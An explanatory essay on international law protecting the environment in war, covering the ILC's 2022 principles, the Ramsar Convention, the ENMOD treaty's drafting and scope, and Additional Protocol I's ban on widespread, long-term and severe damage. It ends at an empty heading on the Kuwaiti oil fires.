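# Environmental treaties in wartime and the International Law Commission's 2022 principles on the environment in armed conflict

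## The law of war and environmental treaties: the background

Two bodies of international law can protect the environment when states go to war. One is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how states and armed groups may wage war. The other is a large collection of environmental treaties that states wrote mainly for peacetime, and that may or may not still bind them once they are at war. Suppose two neighbouring states are parties to the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty on wetlands. They go to war, and one shells a marsh that the other has placed on the treaty's list of internationally important sites. The law of armed conflict binds the state that fired, but it is less clear whether the Ramsar Convention does too.

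The case is hypothetical, but damage of this kind is common. The Geneva Environment Network's *Protecting the Environment in Armed Conflict* describes how warring parties have polluted water, burned crops, cut down forests and poisoned soil to gain an advantage. Its October 2026 update links to UN reports from that August on southern Lebanon, where conflict damage had severely affected 700,000 people's access to water.

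### How a rule comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states adopted in 1969 and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, sets out the general rules on treaties. A state becomes a party by consenting, often by signing and then ratifying, which means formally confirming its consent. It must then perform the treaty in good faith. A state that never consented has no obligations under the treaty, so if the attacking state had not joined the Ramsar Convention, the owner of the marsh could not invoke that treaty against it.

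States can also join a treaty on narrower terms by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The other party's duties towards the reserving state shrink to the same extent. A state may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations have already mattered for the environment in war. When the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, advised the General Assembly on nuclear weapons in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), some states reminded the judges that they had reserved their position on a ban on severe environmental damage. That ban is in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

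Leaving a treaty takes time. Under the *Convention on Wetlands of International Importance especially as Waterfowl Habitat* (1971), known as the Ramsar Convention, a party may withdraw once it has been in for five years, and its withdrawal takes effect four months after it gives notice. A government therefore could not shell a wetland and withdraw the same day to avoid responsibility. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice. Termination ends a treaty, whereas suspension lets certain parties temporarily stop performing it towards each other. During the suspension, they must do nothing to obstruct the treaty's resumption.

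Customary law binds states without a treaty. It requires a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires that practice. The nuclear weapons opinion shows why the belief matters. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and opponents of the weapons took this as evidence of a customary ban. States that defended a right to use them replied that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. The Court found states "profoundly divided" on the point and declined to find a ban. The United States (2022) made a similar distinction in comments to the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. It wrote that a military manual may record a state's policy rather than its sense of legal duty.

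Customary law remains important in the law of war. All states are parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions but, as the London policy institute Chatham House notes, some have not joined the 1977 protocols. An environmental rule in those protocols binds a state outside them only if the rule has also become customary law. A state that withdraws from a treaty also remains bound by customary law.

In 2022 the International Law Commission adopted 27 principles on the environment and armed conflict and asked the General Assembly to take note of them and commend them to states. The Assembly adopted its resolution that December without a vote, as Barić Punda and Nišević (2023) recount in *The General Assembly Resolution "Protection of the Environment in Relation to Armed Conflicts" of 2022*. The resolution gave the principles standing but did not make them a treaty, and neither Commission texts nor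 General Assembly resolutions bind states by themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of armed conflict, recalled that the Commission neither intended to change the law of war in drafting the principles nor was in a position to do so.

A non-binding text can still be evidence of custom. The Court held that this depends on a resolution's content, how states adopted it, and whether they regard it as stating law. Several of the resolutions against nuclear weapons had drawn many negative votes and abstentions, and did not meet that test. In 1992, the General Assembly declared in a resolution that wanton destruction of the environment, without military necessity, was already illegal. Barić Punda and Nišević report that lawyers treat this statement as reflecting custom, so the owner of the marsh could cite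 it even against a state that had signed very few treaties.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Most legal protection for nature in war comes from general rules about targets. These rules distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, which are anything that is not a military objective. Both the ILC and the ICRC classify the environment as civilian, as Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos points out in the Lieber Institute's *The ILC Draft Principles on Protection of the Environment in Armed Conflict* (2022). Four principles provide most of this protection. The ICRC applied each of them to nature in its 2020 guidelines, which appear in its *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict*.

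Distinction means that an army may attack only military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. An empty forest is not a military objective. If the enemy hides artillery under some of the trees, those trees can become a target, but the rest of the forest does not.

Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected incidental damage is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In a 2009 inventory of the law, which the ICRC reprints alongside its guidelines, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gave the example of burning an entire forest to reach a single minor target.

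Precautions are the feasible steps that commanders must take to avoid or reduce incidental damage. An officer planning to strike a fuel depot beside a river may have to switch to another available weapon or aim point that would keep the fuel out of the water.

Military necessity both permits and limits destruction. Engineers may fell riverside trees that block the line of fire at a crossing they have to defend, but a retreating army may not fell the same trees out of spite. Barić Punda and Nišević argue that necessity also cannot make it lawful to destroy enemy property that was never a military objective.

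These principles largely answer the question about the marsh. If it had no military use, shelling it on purpose was unlawful, whether or not the Ramsar Convention still applied. If the defenders had moved rocket launchers into the reeds, the attacker could fire on them, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. Cases between these two are harder. UNEP's inventory gives the example of a protected area whose illegally extracted resources fund one side's war effort, and leaves open whether that would make the area a lawful target.

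States have also written a few rules specifically about the environment, chiefly ENMOD, the 1976 convention against using environmental modification techniques as weapons, and two articles of Additional Protocol I. These rules have attracted more attention than the general principles, but they probably don't offer more protection. UNEP concluded that the rules that protect the environment indirectly gave "significantly more comprehensive protection" than the environmental ones. Barić Punda and Nišević, drawing on the legal scholar K. Hulme, similarly hold that treating nature as a civilian object has protected it more than any environment-specific rule of war.

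Which rules apply depends on who is fighting. An international armed conflict is between states, while a non-international armed conflict is between a state and armed groups, or among such groups. The environmental rules mostly address wars between states because states negotiated them with such wars in mind. The outcry over American methods in Vietnam directly prompted both ENMOD and the environmental articles in Additional Protocol I. ENMOD covers only harm to "any other State Party", so it does not apply when a government uses environmental modification techniques against rebels on its own territory.

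Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty for civil wars, has no article on the environment, but it protects crops, drinking water installations and irrigation works, and restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. A 2001 amendment also extended the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to civil wars, and one of that treaty's protocols limits incendiary attacks on forests. UNEP therefore slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in 2009 that no treaty rule explicitly addressed environmental damage in these conflicts. Still, few treaty rules protect the environment in civil wars, even though most modern wars are internal. UNEP cited research linking at least 40 percent of the internal conflicts of the previous sixty years to natural resources. The ICRC recommends that parties to a civil war voluntarily apply the environmental rules for wars between states.

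### What environmental treaties require

A multilateral environmental agreement is a treaty among several states that protects some part of the environment. The parties' duties are usually administrative, such as listing sites or species, controlling pollution, reporting, and meeting to review progress. The Ramsar Convention, which has no clause about war, requires each party to list at least one wetland in its territory and to report without delay when human interference is changing a listed site. The parties also consult each other about shared wetlands and water systems, and hold a conference at least every three years.

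It also has no clause that plainly forbids one party to damage another's wetland. Most of its duties concern a state's own territory, so in the example the clearest duty that the shelling triggers is, oddly, the victim's duty to report the damage to its marsh. The victim could argue that the attacker has some duty toward every listed site. Parties must plan so as to promote the conservation of "the wetlands included in the List", and this phrase, unlike the next one in the same sentence, is not limited to wetlands "in their territory". That reading is reasonable, but a duty to plan for conservation is a weak basis for a rule against artillery fire.

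The treaty also allows a party to remove a wetland from the list, or shrink its boundaries, because of "urgent national interests", though the party should as far as possible compensate by protecting habitat elsewhere. Only the state whose territory contains the site has this option, so an invader could not use it. A government could try to use it if it wanted to drain its own marsh to build defences.

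Wartime damage to a marsh matters to states that have no part in the war. The parties to the Ramsar Convention described migratory waterfowl as "an international resource" because the birds cross frontiers, and a flock that loses its breeding ground in one country does not arrive in the next. Pollution also crosses frontiers. According to UNEP, an estimated 12,000 to 15,000 tons of fuel oil entered the Mediterranean after bombs hit the Jiyeh power station in Lebanon in 2006.

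The law protects interests beyond those of the warring states in two ways. First, states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control, as the International Court of Justice recognised in its 1996 opinion. Second, environmental treaties usually have many parties, and under the Vienna Convention, two enemies that suspend a treaty between themselves are released from it only in their relations with each other. They remain bound by it in their relations with the other parties.

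### When both sets of rules apply

Lawyers often deal with the overlap between the law of war and environmental treaties through lex specialis, the idea that a more specific rule guides or displaces a more general one on the same matter. If the law of war displaces the Ramsar Convention, for example, an attack that is lawful under the law of war cannot breach the treaty. If it only guides, the treaty still applies, and lawyers read it in the light of the law of war. The Vienna Convention gives some support to the second approach, because it requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account other relevant rules that apply between the parties.

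The Court used the term in 1996 when it discussed the human right to life. The judges held that this right continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings count as arbitrary. The law of war therefore seems to guide how the human rights treaty is applied more than it displaces the treaty.

Some states argued before the Court that environmental treaties apply in war as well as in peace. Others replied that states had made these treaties for peacetime, without mentioning war, and that reading them as a ban on nuclear weapons would damage confidence in international negotiations. The Court did not choose between these positions. It asked instead whether the treaties imposed "obligations of total restraint during military conflict", and it did not believe that states had meant to give up their right of self-defence to protect the environment. But it said that states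 must take the environment into account when they judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. On this reasoning, Ramsar listing would not rule out every attack on the marsh, but it would be good evidence of the marsh's ecological value, which the attacker has to weigh.

Barić Punda and Nišević conclude that this reasoning supports treating the law of armed conflict as lex specialis relative to environmental law. That is a fair inference, though the judges did not use the term in their passage on environmental treaties. The United States welcomed the ILC's acceptance of the law of war as lex specialis but worried that some of the draft principles might conflict with it. In its final commentary, which Barić Punda and Nišević quote, the ILC takes a middle position. It treats the law of armed conflict as lex specialis where it applies, but accepts that other rules of international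 law still apply so far as they do not conflict with it.

That last condition matters a good deal. The law of war has detailed rules on whether a gunner may fire into a marsh, and those rules could conflict with an environmental treaty. It has few rules that could conflict with a duty to report ecological damage or to attend a conference on waterfowl. Even under the displacing version of lex specialis, such duties could continue during a war, provided that the treaty itself remains in operation.

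Lawyers once commonly held that war ended treaties between enemies. The modern view, which the ILC adopted in its 2011 articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, is that the outbreak of war does not automatically end or suspend them, so each treaty must be examined individually. The drafters of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly left the effect of hostilities open.

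## The 1976 ban on using the environment as a weapon

ENMOD clearly continues to apply in wartime, since it deals only with hostile acts. Lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about which acts it forbids. Some think it bans little more than man-made hurricanes and earthquakes, while others think it also bans burning down a forest to harm an enemy.

### From Vietnam to Geneva

During the Vietnam War, American forces deliberately altered the environment, mainly by spraying herbicides, most notoriously Agent Orange, to strip the leaves from large areas of Vietnamese jungle, and by seeding clouds over Laos to make rain. In *A Sleeping Giant*, a 2024 article that reconstructs the treaty's drafting, Jarose found that the cloud seeding alarmed the US Senate more than the herbicides did, although the seeding trials had produced negligible results. The Senate called for an international ban on extreme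 methods, such as setting off damaging storms or earthquakes.

The US government could accept this without giving up much, because it had already concluded that controlling the weather had little military use. But in July 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States could not agree to a total ban on environmental warfare. The treaty's harm threshold also seems to have come from the US government. In 1974 the Office of the Secretary of Defense specified that any treaty should cover only "long-lasting, widespread or severe" effects, apparently to keep the option of making fog or rain for tactical purposes.

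The Soviet Union then surprised the United States by taking the issue to the United Nations with a draft treaty much broader than the Americans wanted. It would have banned states from developing environmental weapons or preparing to use them. Its list of forbidden acts included some simple and very old methods, such as burning vegetation and flooding land. It is unclear how the two governments reached a compromise, but on 21 August 1975 they submitted identical drafts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. These drafts no longer listed the simple methods.

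Other delegations spent the next year pressing for changes. Argentina stated for the record that it could not accept the draft because it objected to the harm threshold and the definition of a technique, though it joined the treaty in 1987. The General Assembly approved the text on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN disarmament office's treaty page, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. ENMOD entered into force in October 1978.

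### What the articles forbid and allow

The ban is in Article I of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976). Each party agrees not to turn environmental modification techniques to "military or any other hostile use" against another party if their effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The technique must itself be "the means of destruction, damage or injury". Each party also agrees not to assist, encourage or induce others to do so. A party therefore could not lend aircraft to an ally outside the treaty for such an attack.

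The ban applies in peacetime as well as in war, so a government at peace with a rival would still breach Article I if it manipulated rainfall to ruin the rival's harvest. The ban has no exception for military necessity or proportionality, so a commander cannot justify a breach by the advantage gained.

Article II defines an environmental modification technique as any technique for changing "the dynamics, composition or structure" of the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The Earth here includes its living things, crust, waters and atmosphere. The word "deliberate" excludes collateral damage. When other delegates in Geneva asked which effects the treaty would cover, the American delegate, Joseph Martin, answered that it should not cover incidental ones such as bomb craters and vehicle exhaust.

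The ban therefore does not cover shellfire that happens to start a landslide, but it might cover shelling a slope to bring it down on a town. On Jarose's analysis, the attacker must intend some environmental change but need not intend its full extent, so a state that meant to flood one valley could still be responsible for flooding three.

Under Article III, the treaty does not hinder peaceful use of the same techniques, and the parties undertake to exchange scientific information about such use. Article IV requires each party to take whatever measures "it considers necessary" to prevent breaches under its jurisdiction, which leaves governments plenty of discretion. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), two ICRC legal advisers, report in their commentary *ENMOD* that Uruguay and Senegal have made violations a crime, and that Canada, Denmark and Norway cover the ban in their military manuals.

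### How much harm is enough

The treaty does not define "widespread", "long-lasting" or "severe". The negotiators did so in a set of Understandings, which they sent to the General Assembly along with the draft. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987), the official record of Argentina's accession, reprints them:

- Widespread effects cover an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
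- Long-lasting effects last for a period of months, or approximately a season.
- Severe effects seriously or significantly disrupt or harm human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

States rely heavily on the Understandings, although these are not part of the treaty. At the first review conference, in 1984, the Italian delegate described them as virtually an integral part of the treaty.

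Article I joins "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe" with "or", so an attack has to meet only one of the definitions. Damage across 400 square kilometres would probably count as widespread even if it lasted only a week. Poison that ruined one small lake for two seasons would count as long-lasting. Additional Protocol I joins similar words with "and", which makes its harm threshold much higher. The negotiators also stated that their definitions were for ENMOD alone, so lawyers cannot simply apply them to the Protocol.

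Even when the harm threshold is met, the ban applies only if another party suffers destruction, damage or injury. Jarose holds that this harm must actually occur, not just be predicted. That fits the wording of Article I, but Article V provides for help to a party that is "likely to be harmed", so a state could probably complain before the damage was complete.

A further Understanding lists phenomena that these techniques could cause: earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in the ecological balance of a region, and changes in weather or climate patterns, ocean currents, the ozone layer or the ionosphere. The negotiators agreed that if a state produces any of these through hostile use of a technique, the result would meet the harm threshold or could reasonably be expected to. They added that the list was not exhaustive. In 1976 the Dutch delegate, van der Zee, could think of only minor hostile acts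 that would remain lawful, such as creating or clearing fog, or diverting a creek near a border.

### A clear case and a doubtful one

A party would breach the treaty if it sprayed herbicide over 1,000 square kilometres of another party's forest to deny cover to that party's troops. The purpose is military, the attacker means to kill the plants, the area is well over several hundred square kilometres, and the other state loses timber and wildlife. When the British delegate asked about herbicides during the negotiations, Martin replied that the treaty would prohibit using them to upset a region's ecological balance. The second review conference adopted the same position in 1992.

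By contrast, the cloud seeding over Laos, which helped inspire the treaty, would probably not have breached it, because the results were too slight to injure anyone.

The Kuwaiti oil fires are harder to classify. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq deliberately set fire to oil wells and polluted the sea. Iraq was not a party to ENMOD, but Argentina called its actions a "clear-cut example" of what the treaty prohibits, and at least three other states took a similar view. The legal scholar Laura Edgerton disagreed, arguing that Iraq had not deliberately manipulated natural processes because it was not trying to change the climate.

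Whether the fires breached the ban depends largely on why Iraq lit them. If its commanders wanted smoke to darken the sky, they intended to change the atmosphere, and the case for a breach would be strong. If they wanted to destroy Kuwait's oil income, the smoke looks more like the incidental damage that Martin had excluded.

### How far Article II reaches

The argument over the oil fires is part of a more general one about what it means to manipulate a natural process. Most commentators have taken the narrow view that a state does so only if it unleashes a force of nature and that force does the damage. Adam Roberts thought ENMOD relevant only to damage by the forces of the environment, not to damage to the environment. Yoram Dinstein likewise required the attacker to use a natural process as a weapon. Emily Crawford, who also reads the treaty narrowly, concluded that it had no practical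 value because nobody can create earthquakes or tsunamis at will.

The preamble and the negotiations support this reading. The preamble refers to the danger of "new means of warfare", and the negotiators never added the more realistic examples that several delegations requested for the list of phenomena.

Jarose argues that any deliberate method can count, however simple, including burning, poisoning and moving earth or water. She starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, as the Vienna Convention requires, and finds that this does not settle the question. A "technique" can be a scientific procedure or a way of doing something, and natural processes include plant growth as well as cyclones.

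Jarose then looks for later agreement among the parties and finds it in the 1992 conclusion on herbicides. Only 32 of the 55 parties attended that conference, but the others had notice of it and none protested when the General Assembly endorsed the result, so she treats it as binding on the treaty's meaning. Spraying herbicide is much like dusting crops, and it kills plants directly without setting off any force of nature. The narrow reading therefore holds only if herbicides are a special exception, which Jarose considers absurd, since they came up in 1976 because a delegate happened to ask about them.

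The drafting history also supports Jarose's case. A 1975 Canadian working paper, which other delegations consulted during the talks, listed burning vegetation, diverting rivers and starting avalanches among the feasible techniques. When South Korea joined the treaty, it declared that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers fell within Article II, using wording from the broad Soviet draft. Martin explained that the negotiators had chosen examples that would always breach the treaty, which is why the list seems so extreme. Jarose thinks later lawyers were wrong to treat that list as the outer limit of the ban. She traces one version of the error through a chain of citations, from a 2004 article back to a single commentary by the Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat.

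Her argument about technology is convincing, because it would be strange for a treaty to cover crop-spraying aircraft and no other simple method. Her treatment of "natural processes" is weaker. If killing a plant manipulates a natural process because the plant stops photosynthesising, then almost any deliberate destruction of nature qualifies, and the phrase barely limits the treaty's scope. The parties have not settled the matter. In 1992 the Canadian delegate complained that some of them still regarded ENMOD as a futuristic treaty that somehow also covered herbicides.

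Jarose applies her reading to several modern cases, including the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine, if Russia did it on purpose, and debris from anti-satellite weapons. She also suggests that China may have breached ENMOD by building military bases on coral reefs in the South China Sea and so harming Vietnam, a party to the treaty. This last example probably goes too far, because Article I requires the technique to be "the means of" damage to another party. China built up the reefs to obtain bases, and any loss to Vietnam's fisheries was a side effect.

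Opinion may be moving towards the broader reading. A 2003 ICRC factsheet described the ban in terms of hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate. The May 2026 edition, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, adds upsets in the ecological balance of a region. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken go further and endorse Jarose's view that low-technology methods can breach the treaty.

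### What remains free, and who checks

ENMOD bans only the use of environmental weapons, so parties may still research, build and store them. The Soviet draft of 1974 would have restricted all three. The knowledge that parties exchange for peaceful purposes could also help a state with hostile aims.

The ban also does not cover harm to states that have not joined the treaty. Some delegations wanted to protect every state, but the majority thought that non-parties would then have no reason to join. In a 1983 declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, the Netherlands extended its duties under Article I to any non-party that itself respects that article.

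The treaty has no inspectors, regular reporting or permanent organisation of its own. Checking begins only when a party suspects a breach, and Article V provides two procedures for it.

One of the two procedures is a Consultative Committee of Experts. Any party can request it, and the UN Secretary-General must convene it within a month. Every party, including the suspected state, may appoint an expert. The experts can ask governments and international organisations for information, and they establish facts but may not vote on matters of substance. Their summary goes to all parties and must include all the views they heard, so a denial by the suspected state's expert would appear alongside the evidence. The committee is the more dependable procedure because no state can veto its creation.

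The other is a complaint to the UN Security Council, with supporting evidence. The Council may investigate, and the parties must cooperate if it does. If it decides that a violation has harmed a party or is likely to, the others must assist that party on request. The weakness is that China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all parties to ENMOD, could each veto action against themselves as permanent members of the Council. Jarose accepts this, but argues that an accusation based on a binding treaty would still add to the diplomatic pressure on a violator.

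No party has ever made a formal complaint, according to Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, and no court case has arisen under the treaty. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the ban, because states never developed most of the weapons the negotiators imagined, and the narrow reading gives victims of simpler methods little reason to complain.

### Membership and review

ENMOD had 78 parties in March 2026, far fewer than most treaties on the law of war. France has not joined, and few African or Middle Eastern states have. Only nine states, including China, had joined in the previous twenty years. In October 2024, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged to consider joining. The total was already 78 in January 2024, so the pledges had not yet led to a net increase.

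The parties have held only two review conferences. The first, in 1984, reaffirmed Article II without clarifying it, and the second, in 1992, produced the conclusion on herbicides. According to UNODA, attempts at both to clarify or remove the harm threshold failed for lack of consensus. In 2013 the Secretary-General asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference, and fewer than the ten needed replied in favour. A majority of the parties can still call one at any time, but Murphy and Obregón Gieseken report no such move and write that it would take renewed political will.

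### Geoengineering and the line between peaceful and hostile use

Some of the renewed interest in ENMOD comes from proposals for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. One method would be to spray particles into the stratosphere. In *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection of studies, Lazard (2026) describes evidence that this could start to lower global temperatures within months. It would also change rainfall, and climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier. Two resolutions on solar geoengineering have failed at the UN Environment Assembly, and Murphy and Obregón Gieseken note that the subject still divided governments there in December 2025.

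Security concerns have grown with the technology. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that some in American policy circles now treat the ability to modify the climate as a matter of national security, and asks what would happen if a state used it as a weapon. In India, similar fears centre on China's Sky River project, which aims to redirect moisture across the Tibetan Plateau. Razdan (2026), in *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground*, writes that floods in Assam in 2018 led Indian security officials to ask whether weather control could be used to exert pressure or wage war.

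India and China are both parties to ENMOD, so the treaty would apply between them. If China disrupted the monsoon to harm India, it would clearly breach the treaty, because changes in weather patterns are on the negotiators' list. But if China made rain for its own farmers and India's rains failed as a result, the use would be peaceful, and ENMOD would not forbid it however bad the drought. India could still invoke the general duty not to harm the environment of other states. It would struggle to prove a hostile purpose, and with current models it might also struggle to prove that China had caused the drought.

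There is a separate dispute over whether states should develop solar geoengineering even for peaceful purposes. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents an argument by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues that international law requires states not to develop it, test it outdoors or deploy it. They were responding in part to a UNEP working paper from May 2026, which concluded that the technology was not viable for now but that further research under global oversight would be prudent. A commitment like the one they propose would restrict development, which ENMOD does not restrict. Other scholars, including Jeffrey McGee and Kerryn Brent, have suggested using ENMOD as a forum for governing solar geoengineering. The parties would probably have to hold their first conference since 1992 to do so.

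## The 1977 ban on severe environmental damage in war

Articles 35 and 55 of Additional Protocol I cover damage that ENMOD does not, because ENMOD applies only when a state deliberately manipulates a natural process to harm another. The articles apply to any way of fighting, including ordinary bombing, and to side effects as well as deliberate destruction. But their harm threshold is so high that lawyers could not agree whether Iraq crossed it in 1991 by setting fire to Kuwait's oil fields.

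The Protocol came out of a diplomatic conference held in Geneva from 1974 to 1977. Some of the delegates who worked on environmental protection wanted to protect nature in war as an end in itself, while others wanted to protect it because people need it to survive. The conference adopted an article for each view. The United Kingdom, which held the second view, had voted in committee against the article based on the first.

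### The wording of the two articles

Article 35(3) prohibits "methods or means of warfare which are intended, or may be expected, to cause" damage to the natural environment that is "widespread, long-term and severe". It comes directly after the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, among the Protocol's general limits on how states may fight. Wiheba (2025), in *The International Law of Armed Conflict and the Natural Environment*, infers from this placement that the article protects nature itself as well as people. An army that poisoned a vast, uninhabited stretch of tundra could breach Article 35(3) without harming anyone.

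Article 55 is one of the Protocol's rules on civilian objects. It begins with a duty to take care "in warfare to protect the natural environment" against damage of the same gravity. It then repeats the ban on methods and means, but for damage that would also "prejudice the health or survival of the population". The drafters wrote "population" rather than "civilian population", which makes sense for damage that would outlast the war and harm former soldiers as well as civilians. The poisoned tundra would probably fall outside this second ban if nobody depended on its rivers or herds.

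Both bans depend on what the attacker intended or could foresee, not on what happened. An army that sets out to burn down an enormous forest can breach them even if rain puts out the fire, but one that causes a disaster nobody could have foreseen does not breach them. ENMOD is different, at least on Jarose's reading, because a breach requires actual harm.

Lawyers have not settled how likely the damage must be for the ban to apply. Wiheba reads "expected" as covering incidental damage that is likely or reasonably foreseeable, but leaves open how certain a commander must be before calling off an attack. One possible answer draws on the precautionary principle endorsed by states in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. A state could not then plead military urgency to justify using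 a weapon if it did not know how far or how long the weapon would damage nature. Wiheba accepts that reading environmental law into the Protocol this way could restrict fighting far more than many states do now.

It is also unclear whether to assess the damage from each attack separately or from several attacks together. Both articles refer to "methods or means of warfare", not single attacks. Burning one oil well would not do enough damage to break the ban, but burning several hundred might. If each well were assessed separately, an army could destroy a whole oil field without breaking the ban, so it makes more sense to count all the damage from a plan to burn the field. It is harder to say whether the damage from months of air strikes on unrelated targets should be counted together.

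The ILC interprets the duty of care as a duty to be vigilant, which includes considering the foreseeable effects of a weapon and how fragile the terrain is. The duty requires effort rather than a particular result, so a commander who never asked what a weapon might do to a region's only aquifer could arguably breach it even if the aquifer survived.

Article 55 also bans attacks on the environment in reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Without the ban, a state whose forests the enemy had illegally burned might claim a right to burn the enemy's forests in return. The ban applies regardless of how severe the damage is, so it covers even small reprisals.

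The United Kingdom accepted this ban only conditionally. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to take measures that Article 55 would otherwise prohibit if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on the things the Protocol protects. It would take these measures only after a formal warning, and only to make the enemy stop.

### How much damage is too much

The Protocol does not define "widespread", "long-term" or "severe", but damage must be all three to fall under the ban. The ban would not cover a spill that ruined a huge area for one summer, or one that permanently destroyed a single small lake.

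The conference records give the most detail on the meaning of "long-term". Wiheba recounts that some delegates measured it in decades and mentioned twenty or thirty years as a minimum. A working group called Biotope suggested perhaps ten years or more. The official report concluded that the period required could not be stated with certainty, but that most delegates seemed to assume the article would not normally cover the incidental damage of conventional warfare.

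Some delegates gave the French battlefields of the First World War as an example of damage that the ban would not cover. This example fits badly with a test based on how long damage lasts, because shelling contaminated parts of the ground near Verdun so heavily that the French authorities still restrict access more than a century later. These delegates were therefore probably thinking less about how long the damage lasted than about the familiar way armies had caused it.

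The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) urges states to adopt a lower standard and treat damage as long-term if it lasts in the range of several years. The table compares this reading with the negotiators' views and with ENMOD.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I: the negotiators | Additional Protocol I: the ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure | Several hundred square kilometres |
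| Duration | Months, or about a season | Decades, according to some delegates | Several years |
| Severity | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets | No general definition; Article 55 adds harm to the population's health or survival | Large-scale disruption or damage to an ecosystem, or large-scale harm to the population's health or survival |
| How many criteria the damage must meet | One | All three | All three |

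The ICRC's figure for area matches ENMOD's, even though ENMOD's negotiators said their definitions applied only to that treaty. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had already defended this borrowing in 1997, arguing that ENMOD offered the only legal definition available. The ICRC does not borrow ENMOD's figure for duration, a single season, which is much shorter than any period the Protocol's negotiators seem to have considered.

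The ICRC's "several years" is a reasonable reading of "long-term". Under the Vienna Convention, drafting records are only a secondary aid to interpretation, and these records show no agreement that the term means decades. But a state accused of a breach could still cite them, and no international court has settled the question.

States have said less about severity. The Netherlands suggested to the ILC that lawyers should use the latest science to judge damage by its effect on what an ecosystem does. The loss of a mangrove forest would then include the loss of the fish that breed there and of the coast's shelter from storms. This would make the threshold easier to reach, because damage to a fairly small area can have large effects elsewhere.

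Many lawyers doubt that the ban has much practical value. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, reports that some consider the three-part standard nearly impossible to meet, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes the ban as rarely invoked. The ICRC replies that lawyers and armed forces dismiss the ban too readily and that they can interpret it using the available sources. Those sources may be good enough for the area criterion, but the duration criterion is still a real problem for a military lawyer who has to choose between several years and several decades.

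### Why no military advantage excuses the damage

The ICRC describes the 1977 ban as a maximum that applies regardless of military necessity or proportionality. Under the principle of proportionality, greater harm can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. The Protocol would forbid a state to make a large river basin toxic for a generation even if that would win the war.

The ban also applies when the part of nature under attack is a military objective. For example, an army may not use a method that it expects to destroy a whole region's forests for decades, no matter how many enemy guns the forests hide.

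According to the ICRC, the threshold is high because the rule has no exceptions. This is sensible for a rule against catastrophes, because a government losing a war will tend to overstate the advantage of almost anything. The high threshold also means that the rule has little effect on ordinary fighting. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, kept the three adjectives in its later war crime of environmental damage but added a test of military advantage.

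### The rules for lesser damage

Damage below the threshold can still be unlawful. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to the environment, as they do to a house or a bridge. Suppose an army bombs a fuel depot and expects the smoke and spilled fuel to spoil 20 square kilometres of farmland for two years. The damage would fall well short of "widespread", but the attack would be illegal if the damage was excessive compared with the depot's military value, or if the army could feasibly have avoided it.

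A minority holds that these ordinary rules do not protect all of nature, because a part of the environment counts as a civilian object only if people use it or would suffer from its loss. On this view, a bush in an empty desert has no protection, and a commander need not consider it. El Salvador and Croatia told the UN General Assembly that they did not support classifying the environment as civilian, and the United States has questioned whether environmental harm always matters to proportionality.

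The ICRC rejects the minority view. It argues that science has made the disagreement less important, because armies can no longer plausibly assume that destroying forests or polluting groundwater will not affect civilians. The argument is convincing for forests and groundwater but less so for the bush.

More specific rules protect certain parts of the environment. The guidelines that the ICRC published in 2020 list several of them:

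- Armies may not destroy things that civilians need to survive, such as crops and drinking water, even when these are part of nature.
- They must take particular care if they attack dams, dykes or nuclear power stations, and Additional Protocol I forbids most attacks on these that could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.
- An occupying power may use public land and forests but must preserve them, under a rule called usufruct.

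None of these rules depends on the harm threshold, and neither does the ban on destruction without military necessity.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires and spill

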